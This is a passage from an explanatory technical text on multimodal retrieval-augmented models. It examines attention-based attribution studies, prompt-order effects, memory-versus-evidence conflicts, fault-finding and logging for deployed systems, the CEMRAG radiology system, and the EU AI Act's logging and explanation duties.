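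Zhao and colleagues found much less benefit from ALFAR when they ran it themselves. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, it did better than ordinary prompting in five, worse in six and the same in one. Its largest loss was 5.31 points, with LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek, and its largest gain was 2.38 points, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions. MAD-RAG did better than ALFAR in all 12, though in one case by only 0.34 points. But Zhao and colleagues developed MAD-RAG, and they mostly used pre-selected passages. They also compared only the methods' accuracy, not the two explanations.

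Both explanations may be right, because they concern different quantities. According to Zhao and colleagues, the imbalance behind ALFAR is between the image and the answer-bearing tokens of the passage in the early layers. Their own figures compare the image's share of attention in the last layer with and without a passage. Suppose that adding a passage lowers the image's share from 80% to 60%, and that the passage gets 30%, of which the two tokens of the date get 1%. The image has lost a quarter of its attention, but the date still gets very little because most of the passage's share has gone to other words.

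Zhao and colleagues have some evidence for this third possibility. They found that the three passage tokens with the most attention were mostly function words, digits and irrelevant terms.

An experiment could decide between the diagnoses by changing the two kinds of attention independently. Using the same model and questions, the experimenter would raise attention to the image while holding the date's share constant, then raise attention to the date while holding the image's share constant, each time taking the difference from the rest of the passage. If only the first change corrects errors, the model was giving too little attention to the image. If only the second does, it was giving too little to the evidence in the text. If both do, the problem was too much attention to irrelevant words. The experimenter would have to repeat this for early and late layers, and sort the questions by whether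 answering them requires a close look at the picture. More attention to the image might correct an error like confusing the church with its lookalike, but not one like overlooking a date in the right passage.

### Prompt order and the contents of image tokens

Using attention weights on image tokens to measure how much an answer draws on the image assumes that those tokens carry only information from the image. In a model with a causal mask, this assumption can fail when retrieved text comes before the image in the prompt, because the image tokens can then absorb information from that text.

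| Order | Image tokens can take in | Passage tokens can take in | Question tokens can take in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, question, passages | no text | image and question | image |
| Image, passages, question | no text | image | image and passages |
| Passages, image, question | passages | no image | passages and image |

When text comes first, the image tokens can absorb information from it.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, showed that text can change how a model represents an image. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a question followed by a picture of a few coloured shapes, then trained a linear classifier to tell from one shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape. The classifier did no better than chance in the early layers, and its accuracy peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at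 chance when the text before the picture was empty, listed all the shapes without asking anything, or described shapes that weren't there.

To test whether the model uses this marking, Song and colleagues computed the average difference between a shape's vectors when the question was about it and when it was not. They then added that difference to the tokens of other shapes. For example, when they added it to a blue cross in a picture with one green shape, the model answered "2" to the question of how many green shapes there were. This method changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and nearly all yes/no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the same length worked less well. The vectors computed from simple shapes also worked on photographs.

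The question also affected how strongly the tokens represented particular features. A prompt about shape or colour strengthened the representation of that feature.

In the freezing experiment, the researchers asked the model about an object to one side of another. From a chosen layer onwards, they held the vectors of the correct object's tokens constant, so later layers could not update them. They then measured the gap between the model's scores for the correct object's colour or shape and for the other object's. The gap shrank whichever layer the freeze started at, including the final ones, so the model was still using changes to the image tokens late in its processing.

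However, freezing stops every update to those tokens, including updates unrelated to the question. It also leaves later layers with vectors from an earlier stage, which they may handle poorly. Freezing lowered confidence in the correct answer, but the experiment doesn't show how often the answer itself would change. Song and colleagues acknowledge relying heavily on artificial pictures and looking only at shape and colour. They repeated the main measurements on InternVL3-8B.

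The text in these tests was a question or instruction, not a retrieved passage. A passage placed before a photograph could affect the image tokens by the same mechanism, though perhaps less strongly, since a passage doesn't tell the model what to look for. Suppose passage A comes first and mentions a clock on the tower. The tower's image tokens may then represent the clock more strongly. Blocking attention to those tokens would remove this part of A's influence as well as the image's, and the measurement would attribute both to the image. If the photograph comes first, blocking the passage also removes what its tokens took from the photograph, so the measurement would attribute some of the image's influence to the passage. VTRACE, which sums paths through intermediate tokens, can follow such transfers in principle.

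Page scans have the same problem even with no text between them. If a prompt contains three pages, the tokens of the third can take in information from the first two, so a high score for page 3 may partly reflect page 1. Yao, Liu and colleagues found in *Who is in the Spotlight* that the answers of these systems are also highly sensitive to the order of the evidence, particularly with more retrieved items or more types of item.

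An investigator can estimate the effect of the mixing by blocking attention between the photograph and the passages in every layer, while leaving their attention connections to the question and answer intact. The change in the answer's log-probability shows how much the answer depended on the model processing one source in light of the other. Models never see such a mask in training, so the result needs some caution. A simpler check is to repeat the removal tests with the photograph before and after the passages. If the photograph's share is 30% in one order and 60% in the other, no single figure describes its influence.

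### The right region and the wrong answer

The image and text can influence the answer indirectly, which makes their effects hard to separate. A model can also attend directly to evidence without using it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used pictures in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer. They found that early layers attend mostly to text, while deeper layers attend more to the image, concentrating on a few small areas. In those deeper layers, the marked region got more attention per token than the rest of the picture, even when the model answered incorrectly.

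They turned the finding into a method called VEA. They used about 100 annotated examples to pick the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. For a new question, VEA averages the attention of those layers, smooths the resulting map, darkens the areas of the picture that received little attention, and gives the altered picture to the model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a random patch inside the marked region scored higher on this map than a random patch outside it 85.2% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a map averaged over all layers.

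VEA raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models and four sets of questions about documents and text in photographs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had found the evidence but underused it.

This conclusion doesn't follow for half of the models. The researchers could not extract attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 without memory problems, so they altered the pictures for those models using Qwen2.5-VL's attention. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, 11.1 points, which shows that it benefits when another model's attention is used to mark the right region, but not that it had already found the region itself. The four models that used their own attention maps gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which does support the conclusion.

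Even there, "seeing" means only that attention reached the region. A model might attend to the stone over the church door but misread 1893 as 1898, which would be a failure of perception even though the heat map looked right. Darkening the surroundings could also help such a model by removing clutter. Asking the model to copy out the text on the stone would help distinguish this failure from a failure to use what it read, in which the model copies the date correctly but answers with a different one.

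None of these experiments involved retrieval, and their results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that attention moved away from the relevant regions when a passage led to a wrong answer. But OK-VQA asks for outside knowledge about a scene, whereas the documents contain the answer in print. A wrong answer can evidently occur whether attention is on the relevant region or away from it, so an attention map centred on the right region doesn't establish that the answer came from that region.

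### Competition from model memory

The model's memory is a third source of answers, and an experimenter can't remove it by changing the prompt. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested memory against images by pairing pictures of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences. One picture showed a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 such items, the model still preferred the remembered word in 27% of cases when it had the picture.

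Ortu and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that favoured each word. They applied the logit lens to the outputs of every attention head and of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Attention tended to favour the word that fitted the picture, and the feed-forward blocks the remembered one. A small number of heads, mostly in the last layers, strongly favoured one word or the other. The 20 heads that most favoured the word fitting the picture gave about 60% of their attention to image tokens, compared with just under 30% for the 20 that most favoured the remembered word.

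To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers changed the heads' attention weights at the last prompt token, multiplying the image weights of the picture-favouring heads by (1 − λ) and the text weights of the memory-favouring heads by (1 + λ). With a positive λ, LLaVA-NeXT's preference for the remembered word rose from 27% of items to 74%. With a negative λ, it fell to 16%. In Gemma3-12B, it rose as high as 83%, from a baseline that the researchers give as 24% in one place and 18% in another. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

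These heads do not seem to be needed for vision in general. Suppressing their attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about what a picture contains, while removing the image lowered accuracy to chance. The heads also attended to the regions responsible for the conflict. When Ortu and colleagues deleted the 10% to 30% of patches that received the most attention from LLaVA-NeXT's picture-favouring heads, the model favoured the remembered word far more often. Deleting patches chosen by gradients had a smaller effect, and deleting random patches had hardly any. They also cite *Pixels versus Priors* (Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025), which used steering vectors to shift models between relying on the image and relying on memory for simple visual attributes.

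Only part of this carries over to retrieved text. The only text in these prompts was the unfinished sentence, which contained no evidence about the picture, so increasing attention to it strengthened the model's recall. In a retrieval-augmented prompt, the text also includes the retrieved passages. Increasing attention to all the text tokens would strengthen both the date in passage A and any date the model remembers, and the experimenter couldn't tell which had changed the answer. Hua and colleagues found heads that affect whether a model follows a picture or a conflicting caption. Ortu and colleagues did not test whether the heads they identified do the same, and they list other kinds of conflict and longer answers as future work.

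Here too, a model can probably represent both answers at once, and a few late components can probably determine which one it gives. A small change to the prompt might then make the model answer from a different source, even though the evidence is the same.

Retrieved text can also prompt the model to recall a fact from its training. Suppose a passage names the church but gives no date. The name may be enough for the model to answer, as it sometimes was for PaLM. Removing the passage then makes "1893" less likely, so a removal test attributes the date to the passage, even though the passage doesn't contain it. Comparing the passage's text with the answer would show this.

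To tell the three sources apart, an experimenter can make each one give a different date. The experimenter first asks the model about the church by name, without the photograph or the passage, to find the date it learned in training. If that date is 1893, the experimenter can edit the stone in the photograph to show 1911 and the passage to give 1905. A reply of "1905" would then suggest that the date came from the passage, although the photograph may still have helped the model identify the passage as being about the right church.

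## Inspection and accountability in deployment

An investigation of a deployed system starts from an answer that someone has already received, whereas an experimenter chooses the evidence before asking the question. Suppose the system answered "1911" but the church dates from 1893. The operator, the organisation that runs the system, wants to know what to correct. A user or regulator may also want to know who should have prevented the mistake. Their chances of finding out depend on the system's inspectability, the degree to which an outsider can establish from records and tests how a given answer was produced.

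### Finding the fault behind a wrong date

At least five faults could have led to the answer "1911". For each fault, the operator needs to repeat the original run with a different single change.

| Fault | Rerun that would expose it | Record it needs | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever fetched passage B and missed passage A | Put A in the prompt in place of B | Photograph, ranked list with scores, state of the collection | Whoever maintains the retriever or the collection |
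| Passage A gives a false date | Correct the date in A | The version of A that the system fetched | The publisher of A, or the collection's curator |
| The generator mistook the church for its lookalike | Add the church's name to the question | The photograph as the generator received it | The model's developer, or the operator if its software shrank the picture |
| The generator recognised the church, but B outweighed A | Remove B, then restore it in a different position | The whole prompt, in order | The operator, who sets the number and order of passages, or the developer |
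| Model memory overrode the photograph and A | Ask for the date by name alone, then change the date in A | Model version and settings, the whole prompt and the output | The developer, or the operator by changing the model or its instructions |

Adding the church's name to the prompt shows whether the model misread the photograph or gave B too much weight. If the answer changes to "1893", the model had probably not recognised the building. If it stays "1911", the model gives B too much weight even when it has the right name. The name may also prompt the model to recall the date, so the operator should also ask for the date using only the name, without the photograph or retrieved text. Removing B does not distinguish the two errors, because in either case the model then has only A's date to copy.

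If A is wrong, the rerun shows only that the model took its date from A. Outside evidence, such as a parish record, is needed to show that the date is false. The error to correct is in the collection, and the retriever and the generator may both have worked as intended.

If A is missing from the prompt, the ranked list helps locate the fault. If the system passes on only the top five passages and A ranked sixth, the cut-off is the likely cause. If A ranked four-hundredth, the likely cause is the encoder. If the collection never held A, neither the retriever nor the generator could have found it.

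An answer can also change by chance. Suppose the operator repeats the original run and gets "1911" six times in ten and "1893" the other four. A single "1893" after swapping the passages then proves little, because it had a 40% chance of appearing anyway. Ten in a row would have a chance of only 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, if the swap had no effect. The operator should therefore repeat the original run several times before swapping the passages, unless the system always picks the most probable token.

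Faults can also occur together. A photograph taken from an awkward angle can make the retriever fetch passage B and make the generator use it. Replacing B with A and naming the church might then each produce "1893". A successful rerun shows one place where a correction would help, but there may be several. Who should have made the correction depends on who knew of the problem and what they had promised.

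### Records that make a rerun possible

The operator can run these tests only if it saved the necessary records when the system answered. It needs the photograph as uploaded and as each component received it, since software often shrinks pictures. It needs the text or page image of each retrieved item, with its rank and score, and the ranks of some items just below the cutoff. It also needs the assembled prompt, the versions and settings of the retriever, reranker and generator, and the output.

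An exact rerun requires a stored copy of the source text. If the operator keeps only a link and an editor corrects passage A a week after the complaint, the link will lead to a page that gives the right date, and the operator may wrongly blame the model. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, would show that the page has changed but could not restore the old version.

The generator can change too. If a provider updates or withdraws a hosted model, the operator can rerun the old prompt only on a different model. A test on the replacement may help prevent future errors, but it is weak evidence about the original error. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid this problem by keeping the old weights.

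### What each party can examine

Users have the least access. They see the answer and perhaps a citation or a marked region, so they can open the source and check it against the photograph, which can reveal a false date or the wrong building. They can also run a crude version of one of the tests above by adding the church's name and asking again. But they normally can't see what the system retrieved but didn't cite, or change one passage while holding the others constant.

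The operator has the logs and controls the prompt, so it can remove, replace and reorder evidence. If the generator is available only through a closed interface, which returns text without releasing the model, the operator can't read attention weights or activations. It may not get token probabilities either, as was the case with Gemini 3.8 Flash in the GIB-200K tests.

An operator can estimate a missing probability by repeating the question, provided that the service samples its answers. Suppose that removing passage A lowers the probability of "1893" from 0.8 to 0.6. With 25 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

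√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.13,

so a real drop of 0.2 could easily pass for chance. With 100 runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the drop stands out. That is 200 calls to the service to measure the influence of one passage on one answer.

An auditor has whatever access the operator grants or the law compels. With logs alone, an auditor can check what the system retrieved and whether it supports the answer. An auditor who can also rerun stored prompts can test what influenced the answer, and one with access to the weights can use the tracing methods as well. The choice of which answers to audit matters as much as the level of access. If the operator makes that choice, the results apply only to the selected answers.

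The developer can trace activations, mask attention heads and search the training data for a church dated 1911. But a developer that sells a model through an interface sees at most the prompts, not the collection the retrieved passages came from, so it can't tell whether a better passage was available. Nobody has all the evidence about a closed model's answer unless the operator and developer share it. The operator of an open-weight model can run every test except those on the training data, which developers often keep private even when they release the weights.

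### Radiology reports and CEMRAG

Software that drafts radiology reports is a demanding case, because a false finding can lead to the wrong treatment. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that finds similar past chest X-rays and cites their reports in its drafts. According to the paper, this makes the drafts more trustworthy than those of conventional generators. Its main result, a Recall@5 above 0.95 on clinically relevant findings, measures how well the search works, not whether the drafts use the reports they cite.

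The cited reports also describe other patients. Passage A can establish when the church in the photograph was built, but an earlier patient's report cannot establish that this patient has fluid around the lung. That evidence must come from this patient's own records, in this case the X-ray. A cited report can show how a radiologist described a similar picture, but a checker who uses it to verify the finding in the draft is using the wrong evidence.

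Soda, Salmè and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG*, tried to make such a system easier to inspect. Their system, CEMRAG, adds a short list of visual concepts to the prompt. An encoder called CXR-CLIP turns the X-ray into an embedding. The software then approximates that embedding as a mixture of embeddings for 200 two-word phrases, the most frequent in the training reports, such as "pleural effusion". It chooses weights α that minimise

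‖C·α − v‖² + 2λ·Σ α(j), with every α(j) ≥ 0,

where *v* is the embedding of the X-ray, the columns of *C* are the embeddings of the phrases (both centred and scaled to length one), and λ is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The five phrases with the largest weights become keywords.

The system uses the same embedding to find the three most similar X-rays in the training collection. The prompt contains the image tokens, then the keywords and the reports for those three X-rays, with an instruction to treat sentences containing a keyword as more relevant. Because the image comes first, the retrieved text can't alter the image tokens, which removes one source of mixing between image and text.

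Soda and colleagues compared the full prompt with versions that left out the keywords, the reports or both. The table gives their results with LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. The F1 score measures how closely the generated report agrees with the radiologist's on 14 labels, which software extracts from both. For IU X-Ray, the smaller collection, the retrieved reports came from MIMIC-CXR.

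| Prompt | MIMIC-CXR, no extra training | MIMIC-CXR, after training | IU X-Ray, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.255 | 0.470 | 0.326 |
| Image and keywords | 0.401 | 0.476 | 0.336 |
| Image and reports | 0.498 | 0.477 | 0.468 |
| All three (CEMRAG) | 0.502 | 0.488 | 0.501 |

The keywords did not reduce accuracy by this measure, and after training they increased it somewhat. Without extra training, the difference of 0.004 between the last two rows is not statistically significant. Results on other measures were mixed. After training on MIMIC-CXR, keywords without reports gave the best match on clinical terms and the relations between them. These comparisons show that keywords and reports influence the output on average, but they do not identify the source of any single finding.

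The keyword list gives only limited insight into the model. With the chosen settings, 31.3% of the keywords appear in the radiologist's report, or about 1.6 of every five. Some of the rest may be true findings that the radiologist worded differently or left out, so the figure probably understates the keywords' accuracy. In the LLaVA-Med version, the keywords come from CXR-CLIP, but a different image encoder supplies the generator's image tokens. The keywords therefore describe how CXR-CLIP represents the X-ray, which may differ from how the generator represents it.

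Soda and colleagues also draw heat maps of the regions that make the image match a keyword. In one example, the map for "endotracheal tube" follows the tube in the patient's windpipe. A map that highlighted the wrong part of the chest would be a reason to distrust the keyword. But Soda and colleagues acknowledge that the maps explain the image encoder, not how the language model turns several concepts into sentences.

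Their examples include several of the faults from the church case. One draft, written with retrieved reports but no keywords, placed a catheter in the left jugular vein when it was in the right. They attribute this error to details carried over from similar cases. CEMRAG put the catheter on the correct side but still reported mild congestion of the lung's blood vessels, which the reference report does not mention. In another case, the draft written with retrieved reports alone described the lungs as clear and missed shadows at the base of both.

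In their failure analysis, Soda and colleagues trace some errors to wrong keywords. For one X-ray, the keyword list included "moderate cardiomegaly", and the draft described an enlarged heart that the reference report did not. In other cases the keywords were right but the language model did not use them, as when it left out "vascular congestion". The list helps to locate faults, because a developer would fix the first problem in the concept extractor and the second in the language model.

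However, the diagnosis of the enlarged heart rests on a match between a keyword and a sentence. One of the three retrieved reports might also have mentioned an enlarged heart, or the generator might have misread the X-ray. To find out, an operator could delete the keyword and score the same draft again, then do the same with each report. CEMRAG takes about 2.55 seconds per image on one NVIDIA A100 processor, so removing the five keywords and three reports one at a time would take roughly 20 seconds. Testing all 256 combinations would take about 11 minutes, which is too slow for every patient but practical for a disputed report.

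### Does retrieval make a system easier to hold to account?

Holding someone to account for a wrong answer requires locating the fault. The argument for retrieval is that it makes this easier because a retrieval-augmented system, unlike a plain model, leaves a record of the evidence that was available.

Only some kinds of accountability require knowing which component failed. A hospital can owe a patient compensation for a wrong report even if no one knows where the error arose, much as a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. But someone must find the fault to correct the system, or to decide whether the hospital, the software supplier or the model's developer should pay.

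Retrieval systems produce ranked lists and prompts as they run, but software can discard both as soon as it has the answer, so the operator has to save them for later inspection. An operator can also log the photograph, question and output of a model without retrieval. Retrieval adds a list of outside items that the operator can remove or replace.

The conclusion also needs a third premise, that the records retrieval adds help accountability more than the components it adds hurt it. When a model without retrieval gives the wrong date, it has either misread the photograph or relied on incorrect information from training. With retrieval, the system may also have retrieved the wrong item, used a false source, or given bad evidence more weight than good. If nobody can run the tests that distinguish these causes, having more of them makes it easier for each party to blame another. The argument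 therefore works for systems with complete logs and a way to rerun them, but it is much weaker for systems that only display their sources.

#### Visible sources do not show use

Soda and colleagues make this objection themselves, describing the transparency of ordinary retrieval as passive because it shows what information was available but not how the model used it. Earlier experiments on post-rationalisation showed that a citation can name a source that had no part in producing the answer.

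A log is valuable as the starting point for a test. An operator that has logged passage A can delete it and measure the effect, which is easier than deleting a date from the memory of a model without retrieval. Being able to run such tests answers the objection for operators and for auditors whom they allow to run them, but not for a patient or user who sees only a list of sources.

#### Displayed evidence may raise unwarranted trust

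A citation or highlighted region can make a wrong answer look as if someone had checked it. It can also help readers catch mistakes, and without it they have to accept or reject the answer blindly. Both effects are plausible, and only experiments with readers can show which is larger in a given setting. Soda and colleagues suggest that keywords and reference cases could make a radiologist's review more efficient, but they scored reports with software and analysed examples, so the suggestion still needs testing with radiologists.

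An experiment of this kind has to count accepted errors separately from overall accuracy, because one can rise while the other falls. In an invented example, readers judge 100 drafts, 90 of them right and 10 wrong.

| | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 86 |
| With highlighted regions | 88 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 92 |

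With the highlights, readers make 92 correct judgements instead of 86 because they doubt fewer good drafts, but they also miss one more error. This result might satisfy a company that wants faster approval, but not a patient whose finding was missed.

The result also depends on the kind of error. If every wrong draft in the experiment comes with a region that plainly contradicts it, the highlights will look helpful. If the region is plausible but irrelevant, or if the cited passage supports the wrong date because it concerns the lookalike church, readers may do worse than with no evidence. A fair test would include both kinds of error and add a group of readers who see evidence from unrelated answers. If these readers also accept more drafts, the mere presence of evidence has raised their trust. The experimenters should also record whether people opened the source, since it can't help them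 catch a mistake if they don't read it.

#### Records can expose private data

A complete log contains the user's photographs and sometimes other people's information. In a hospital version of CEMRAG, the record of one draft would include the reports of three other patients. Showing those reports to staff who are not treating these patients may reveal more than the staff should know. The leaked catheter example suggests that details of one patient's case may also end up in another's report.

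An operator can reduce the exposure of personal data by replacing names with codes, limiting who may open the log and deleting it after a fixed period. It can also let an auditor run the tests on the operator's premises and take away only the results. These measures make faults harder to find. Nobody can put a deleted report back into the prompt, and a log that holds only codes is useless if the underlying report is gone. Blurring a patient's photograph to protect privacy may remove the detail that the model misread.

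Keeping all records indefinitely is thus hard to justify, as is keeping none. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for as long as people are likely to complain, and to keep the relevant record longer if someone does. But an error that surfaces years later, such as a missed tumour, may be impossible to trace.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) makes parts of this inspection a legal duty, but mainly for systems that it classes as high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Those laws include rules on medical devices, so software that drafts radiology reports could fall under Annex I. Systems can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as assessing eligibility for public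 benefits or selecting job applicants. An app that estimates when a church was built would fall under neither annex.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These contents are close to those of a retriever's log. A supplier of any other high-risk system could arguably comply without storing retrieved passages, their scores or the order of the prompt's contents.

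Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions covering the system's capabilities and limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which displayed evidence may increase.

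Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems under Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. It is also subject to exceptions in other laws, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A patient whose doctor relied on a drafting system that is high-risk only as a medical device would have no claim under this article.

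The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which left the wording of these four articles as it was.

| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | High-risk under Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

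It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 before December 2027. The article's own date did not change, because the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is elsewhere. But the right depends on the rules that make a system high-risk, and those are in one of the postponed sections.

The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For a retrieval-augmented system, the Act's application could depend largely on whether a new generator or collection counts as a significant change. Requirements for radiology software are also uncertain because the European Union now allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles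 12 to 14 for products under Annex I where product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

The amendments also affect closed interfaces. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could give the provider grounds to demand token probabilities or notice of model updates, if it can show that compliance depends on them. The duty does not automatically give anyone access to the weights. The EU's AI Office can order access and explanations, and require the company to retain data, for some systems outside the product laws, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

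None of these articles requires faithful attribution. They do not mention citations or marked regions, and they set no test of whether a displayed source influenced the output. Articles 13 and 14 call for information that people can use to operate the system, and Article 86 calls for information that people can use to understand a decision. A stricter reading is possible, since an explanation that names the wrong cause is hard to call "meaningful".

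The difference between a usable explanation and a faithful one could matter when a public authority refuses someone a benefit. Suppose the authority's system searches scans of the applicant's documents and reports an income above the limit. The authority explains that the system helped to assess the claim, and that the income on the applicant's payslip was too high. If the payslip does show that income, the explanation is usable, because the applicant can check the figure and contest it. It is still unfaithful if the model took the figure from an old tax form that happens to show the same amount. This applicant loses nothing, but the next applicant's old tax form may show a different amount from the payslip, and an authority that never tested which page the system relies on will not expect the error.
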